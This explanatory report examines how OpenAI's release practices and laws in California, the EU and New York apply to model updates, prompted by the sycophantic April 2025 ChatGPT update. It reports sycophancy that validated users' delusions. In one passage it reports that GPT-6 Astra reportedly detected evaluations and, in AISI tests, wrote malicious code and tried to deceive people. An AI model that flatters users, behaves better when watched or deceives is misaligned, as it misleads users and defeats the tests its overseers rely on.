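A test can stop a release only if OpenAI decides in advance what counts as failure and gives someone the authority to act on it. Without both, staff can weigh a bad result against good ones and launch anyway. OpenAI launched the April 2025 update this way, and a sycophancy score alone wouldn't have prevented it.

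Whether a model passes can depend on which launch rule OpenAI uses. In the self-harm test, 9.9 per cent of Sol's replies broke the company's rules, compared with 3.3 per cent for the previous version. Sol would pass if OpenAI allowed up to 10 per cent, but fail if it required every version to be at least roughly as safe as the last.

A rule that compares each update with the previous version also needs a fixed limit. If OpenAI let each update have a failure rate up to 5 per cent higher than the last, ten updates could raise the rate by 63 per cent without any of them breaking the rule.

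There are good arguments against automatic blocking, because tests can be wrong. When GPT-5.5 got an unexpectedly low score for hateful content, OpenAI investigated and traced the score to requests to translate offensive text, which its rules allow. A model can also fail by chance. If the company ran 20 independent tests, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, at least one would wrongly fail an unchanged model 64 per cent of the time.

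OpenAI could avoid most of these problems by letting a failed test pause a launch instead of cancelling it. Staff could repeat the test, check the grader and then either fix the model or record who overrode the result and why. The GPT-5.5 investigation shows that a false alarm can have a simple explanation. A few days' delay would have done little harm in August 2026, when users already had a version that did better on self-harm.

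OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra lists "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" among the protections for that model and similar ones. This goes further than the 2025 promise in one respect, because it can stop a model before OpenAI's own staff use it. But OpenAI presents it as protection against harmful cyber actions by its most powerful models, and doesn't say there that it applies to routine chat updates or to flattery.

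A test that can block a launch may still miss bad behaviour if the model recognises that it is being tested. According to the AI publication Transformer, GPT-6 Astra was unusually good at detecting evaluations, so it may have behaved better in OpenAI's tests than it would elsewhere. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model in an environment like those involved in the summer's incidents, and it wrote malicious code and tried to deceive people to solve a task. Transformer called the launch irresponsible. Its criticism is a reason to combine formal tests with other evidence, including the judgement of experienced testers, which OpenAI overrode in April 2025.

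### The promised alpha phase

After the rollback, OpenAI planned an opt-in alpha phase in which users would try a model before its launch. There is no clear public sign that OpenAI has opened it.

The closest equivalent is a trial from late 2026. OpenAI planned to merge ChatGPT's Chat and Work tabs in December, and Sottiaux announced that a small group of Pro users would get the combined version first. He invited feedback, and much of it was hostile, according to TechRadar's *‘Every bit of personality I worked hard to craft is completely gone’*. One user complained that casual conversation had become a series of offers and option menus. Others objected that ordinary chats would count towards the same usage limit as their work.

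This resembles an alpha phase because people outside OpenAI could try and criticise the change before most users received it. But the company seems to have chosen the participants, since one wrote that the merged version had simply arrived on their account. The trial also concerned the product's design rather than a new model, although users noticed a change in ChatGPT's manner. They could get something closer to the old Chat by choosing "Latest" in the model menu.

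Some organisations' early access to GPT-6 Astra doesn't count either. ChatGPT subscribers were due to get the model within days (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026), so there was little time to act on any feedback about its personality.

A small trial is better at finding faults that users dislike. Pro users quickly noticed that ChatGPT had become less personable, because they disliked the change, but they might not have complained about flattery. To find flattery, OpenAI would need to ask participants about specific problems, such as whether ChatGPT had agreed with something they knew to be wrong.

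## What company policy and law require when a released model changes

OpenAI made its May 2025 promises voluntarily. When it released the April update, the closest thing to a written rule on which new versions needed extra safety checks was its own Preparedness Framework. California and the European Union have since introduced rules for modified models, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The California and EU rules mainly concern disasters such as biological attacks, so most of them might not apply to an update that makes a model flatter people.

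### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* on 15 April 2025, nine days before it began releasing the sycophantic update. The framework commits the company to testing models for capabilities that could cause severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research).

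The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release outside the company, but it covers incremental updates only if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing a model that reaches the "High" threshold. According to a footnote, models fine-tuned from one that had not reached this threshold "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly.

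The April update almost certainly fell outside this rule, because the rule depends on what a model can do, not how it treats people. OpenAI claimed that the update improved problem-solving in science and maths, but a model reaches the High threshold for biology only if it can meaningfully help a novice make a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI wrote that month that even its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in such areas.

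The rule is also slightly circular, since OpenAI would usually need to test an update to discover an unexpected increase in capability. Ordinary maths and coding scores can give signs of such an increase, but not of a change in the model's manner.

Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. He accused it of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was glad overall that it had updated the framework.

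OpenAI could in theory have made sycophancy a tracked risk. To qualify, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Sycophancy is measurable, and a model that validates delusions can plausibly cause harm. But the harm often builds up over many conversations and OpenAI can withdraw the model, so sycophancy fits the last criterion badly. It would also be hard to show that sycophancy could kill or gravely injure thousands of people.

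In the same revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, although its recent models had reached "medium" risk in that category, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists this among the decisions that worried safety experts shortly before the April update. Keeping the category probably wouldn't have prevented the launch, because a persuasion test measures whether a model can change people's minds, whereas a sycophantic model often agrees with what they already think. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion partly through the Model Spec, which already included an instruction not to be sycophantic.

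### California's SB 53

California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. Its reporting duties were in effect in 2026, according to the National Law Review. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), requires a developer to publish a transparency report no later than the release of a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one.

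The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. OpenAI hasn't published the figure for GPT-4o, so outsiders can't tell whether the law would have covered it.

The law does not define "substantially modified" but requires each large developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) to publish a framework describing how it decides which modifications count as substantial. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to satisfy this law and the EU code, contains no such test. It allows "lighter-touch" evaluations when OpenAI releases an updated model, but does not specify which updates require a new report in California. OpenAI might argue that the Preparedness Framework's rule on updates fills the gap, since the company describes the two documents as complementary.

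The April update would arguably have qualified. The law's provision on counting computing power refers to "subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", which suggests that its drafters considered reinforcement learning a material change. The update involved new post-training and changed ordinary conversations enough for users to notice within hours.

The opposing argument is that the law concerns catastrophic risk, so a modification should count as substantial only if it might affect that risk. OpenAI could reasonably take this view of a personality update, and the law lets the company make the initial decision about whether a modification is substantial.

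Clarification of "substantially modified" may take a long time. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that earlier drafts let the state's attorney general make rules about the law's definitions, but the final version replaced this with recommendations from the Department of Technology. Those recommendations cover only the definitions of "frontier model" and the two kinds of developer, not "substantially modified".

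#### What a report would tell users

Even if a personality update required a report, OpenAI could comply without mentioning sycophancy. The report must give the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses, general restrictions and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, "arising from a single incident". The incident must also involve expert-level help with certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. If a flattering model contributed to 60 suicides in separate conversations, they would probably not count as a single incident. A lawyer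 might argue that releasing the update was the incident, but encouraging suicide would still not fit easily into any of the three categories.

The disclosure duty could still be useful because it would give users a dated notice of the new version. The missing definition matters for cases like OpenAI's May 2026 update to GPT-5.5 Instant, whose notice left out large changes in safety results. If GPT-5.5 Instant is a frontier model and that update was a substantial modification, OpenAI had to publish a transparency report by the day of release.

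A large developer that fails to publish a required report faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only the attorney general can sue for it. A user harmed by an unannounced update would have to rely on other laws, as the families suing over GPT-4o are doing.

A separate California law, described in SB 53's official summary, has required developers since 1 January 2026 to post documentation about training data before releasing a new generative AI system or a "substantial modification" of one. That law might be more relevant to an update like April's, which used people's ratings in training, though the documentation wouldn't show how the model behaved.

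### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Companies can meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice or in another way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The rules apply to models released since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026. Models released before August 2025, such as GPT-4o, have until August 2027 to comply. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT long before that deadline.

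Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), companies with the most capable models must write a Model Report explaining each model's systemic risks (risks of large-scale harm) and why they are acceptable. They must update the report if that justification has been "materially undermined", for example by a material change in the model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances", including through further post-training. If a company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a full risk assessment and update the report before releasing the new version.

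This comes closer to covering the April update than California's law does. Propensities are a model's tendencies, such as sycophancy. The example also mentions post-training, which OpenAI used in April.

However, the change must also undermine the case that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. OpenAI's governance framework lists four such risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation is the most relevant, but OpenAI describes it as "strategic distortion of human behavior" and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. The April model flattered people without any known strategy of that kind. Someone could still argue that a chatbot distorts behaviour on a large scale when it reinforces the beliefs of hundreds of millions of people, whether or not anyone intended it. OpenAI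 calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

OpenAI's description of the duty is also narrower than the code. OpenAI gives a material change in capabilities through post-training as an example of a reason to update a report, but it doesn't mention changes in propensities. Its explanation of when it can skip the six-monthly update for its most capable models also leaves out propensities. The list of reasons isn't exhaustive, so OpenAI hasn't ruled out updating a report when propensities change. But a company that checks only for new capabilities could overlook a change that makes its model more sycophantic.

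Serious incidents are another reason to update a report. Under the code, companies are supposed to look for them in police and media reports and on social media, where users posted many of the April complaints. If someone came to serious harm after a chatbot encouraged a delusion, the company might have to reassess the model, but only after the harm had occurred.

The company must give an updated report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, usually within five business days, but it can do so privately, so users may never see the report. The company must include a changelog of how and why it revised the report. That is a stricter standard than most of OpenAI's release notes meet, but the changelog helps users only if OpenAI publishes it. In the code's transparency chapter, the European Commission (2025) also asks companies to keep their model documentation current and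 to give relevant information to businesses that build on their models.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law for developers of frontier models takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not govern any of the ChatGPT updates released by November 2026. How much it helps users after a personality update will depend, as in California, on which modifications require disclosure, who decides, and whether the developer must report on the model's manner as well as on catastrophic risks. OpenAI's governance framework lists the California and EU rules as ones it was written to meet, but not New York's.

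### The attorneys general's letter

On 9 December 2025, 42 state attorneys general addressed sycophancy in a letter to OpenAI and twelve other companies, as Digital Policy Alert's *42 Attorneys General sent letter to artificial intelligence companies* records. The Attorneys General (2025) defined sycophancy partly in the words of OpenAI's second postmortem, including validating doubts and fuelling anger. They also cited the postmortem as evidence that rewarding thumbs-up ratings can make a model sycophantic.

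They made sixteen demands. These are the ones most relevant to an update.

| Subject | What the letter asked companies to do |
|---|---|
| Testing | Test models for harmful sycophantic and delusional outputs before offering them to the public |
| Publication | Commit to publishing the results, including those on sycophancy, before rollouts |
| Recalls | Use documented recall procedures if they can't stop dangerous outputs |
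| Incident log | Publish incidents, corrective measures and response times, such as 24 hours for high-risk outputs |
| Notice to users | Tell people promptly and directly if they were exposed to potentially harmful outputs |
| Responsibility | Name executives responsible for these risks, and keep decisions about revenue separate from those about safety |

OpenAI would have failed the first two in April 2025 because it had no sycophancy test to run or publish. It did well on recalls, since it began withdrawing the model within days. But the recall only replaced one flattering version with a milder one and couldn't undo advice people had already received.

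Notifying users directly would have been the biggest change. Georgetown Law had asked how OpenAI told users, after the rollback, that the model might have validated their doubts or urged impulsive actions. A public blog post doesn't reach everyone who had such a conversation. OpenAI could have messaged every account that used the withdrawn version, but many people would have ignored the message. Warning only those who had received dangerous answers would have required searching private conversations, which some users would see as a second harm.

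In the letter, the attorneys general argued that existing state laws already required companies to warn users of risks, avoid selling defective products and refrain from unfair or deceptive practices, and that companies without adequate safeguards might be breaking those laws. The letter created no new legal duties, but it asked for a commitment by 16 January 2026. It is unclear whether OpenAI gave one. Its reports on GPT-5.6 later that year still had no sycophancy score.

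OpenAI volunteered the information about thumbs ratings in its postmortem, and companies may publish less if they expect their admissions to appear in legal threats. That is a reason to require incident reports by law, so that candid companies aren't at a disadvantage.

### Two hypothetical updates

Two model updates might fall under different rules even if users would notice much the same change. Suppose OpenAI releases one update to a current frontier model that only rewrites the system prompt, telling the model to match the user's mood, and another that retrains the model with an added reward signal based on users' ratings, and each makes flattering answers twice as common.

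| Rule | New system prompt | New reward signal |
|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework | No extra tests | No extra tests unless capability rises significantly |
| SB 53 | Probably no report | Possibly a report, but not on sycophancy |
| EU code | New risk assessment only if the change undermines the case on systemic risk | Same condition, but the code names post-training as an example |
| Attorneys general's letter | Tests and published results, on a broad reading of "rollouts" | Tests and published results |

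Under California's SB 53, editing the system prompt probably doesn't change the model. The law defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to produce an output, and a system prompt is most naturally part of the input. The quoted phrase might be broad enough to include the prompt, but OpenAI would have the better argument. The new reward signal changes the model's weights, so the dispute would be about whether the modification was substantial.

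The EU code depends less on how a company changes a model. A company must include the system prompt in its Model Report, so a new prompt makes part of the report out of date. That alone doesn't require an immediate update, but the new prompt could materially change the model's propensities. If OpenAI used the prompt to tell the model to steer voters towards a candidate, the case for a new assessment would be strong even though the weights were the same. An instruction to match the user's mood is much less likely to affect a systemic risk.

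SB 53 also doesn't specify whether to compare a new version with the one just before it or with the one in the last transparency report. Only the second comparison would show how small changes add up over several updates.

OpenAI could avoid much of the uncertainty by publishing a short report whenever it changes a model's weights. SB 53 allows a developer to include the required information in a system card, and OpenAI published an addendum for GPT-6 Luna on the day of its October 2026 update. Neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifically requires sycophancy results, so OpenAI would have to include them voluntarily.
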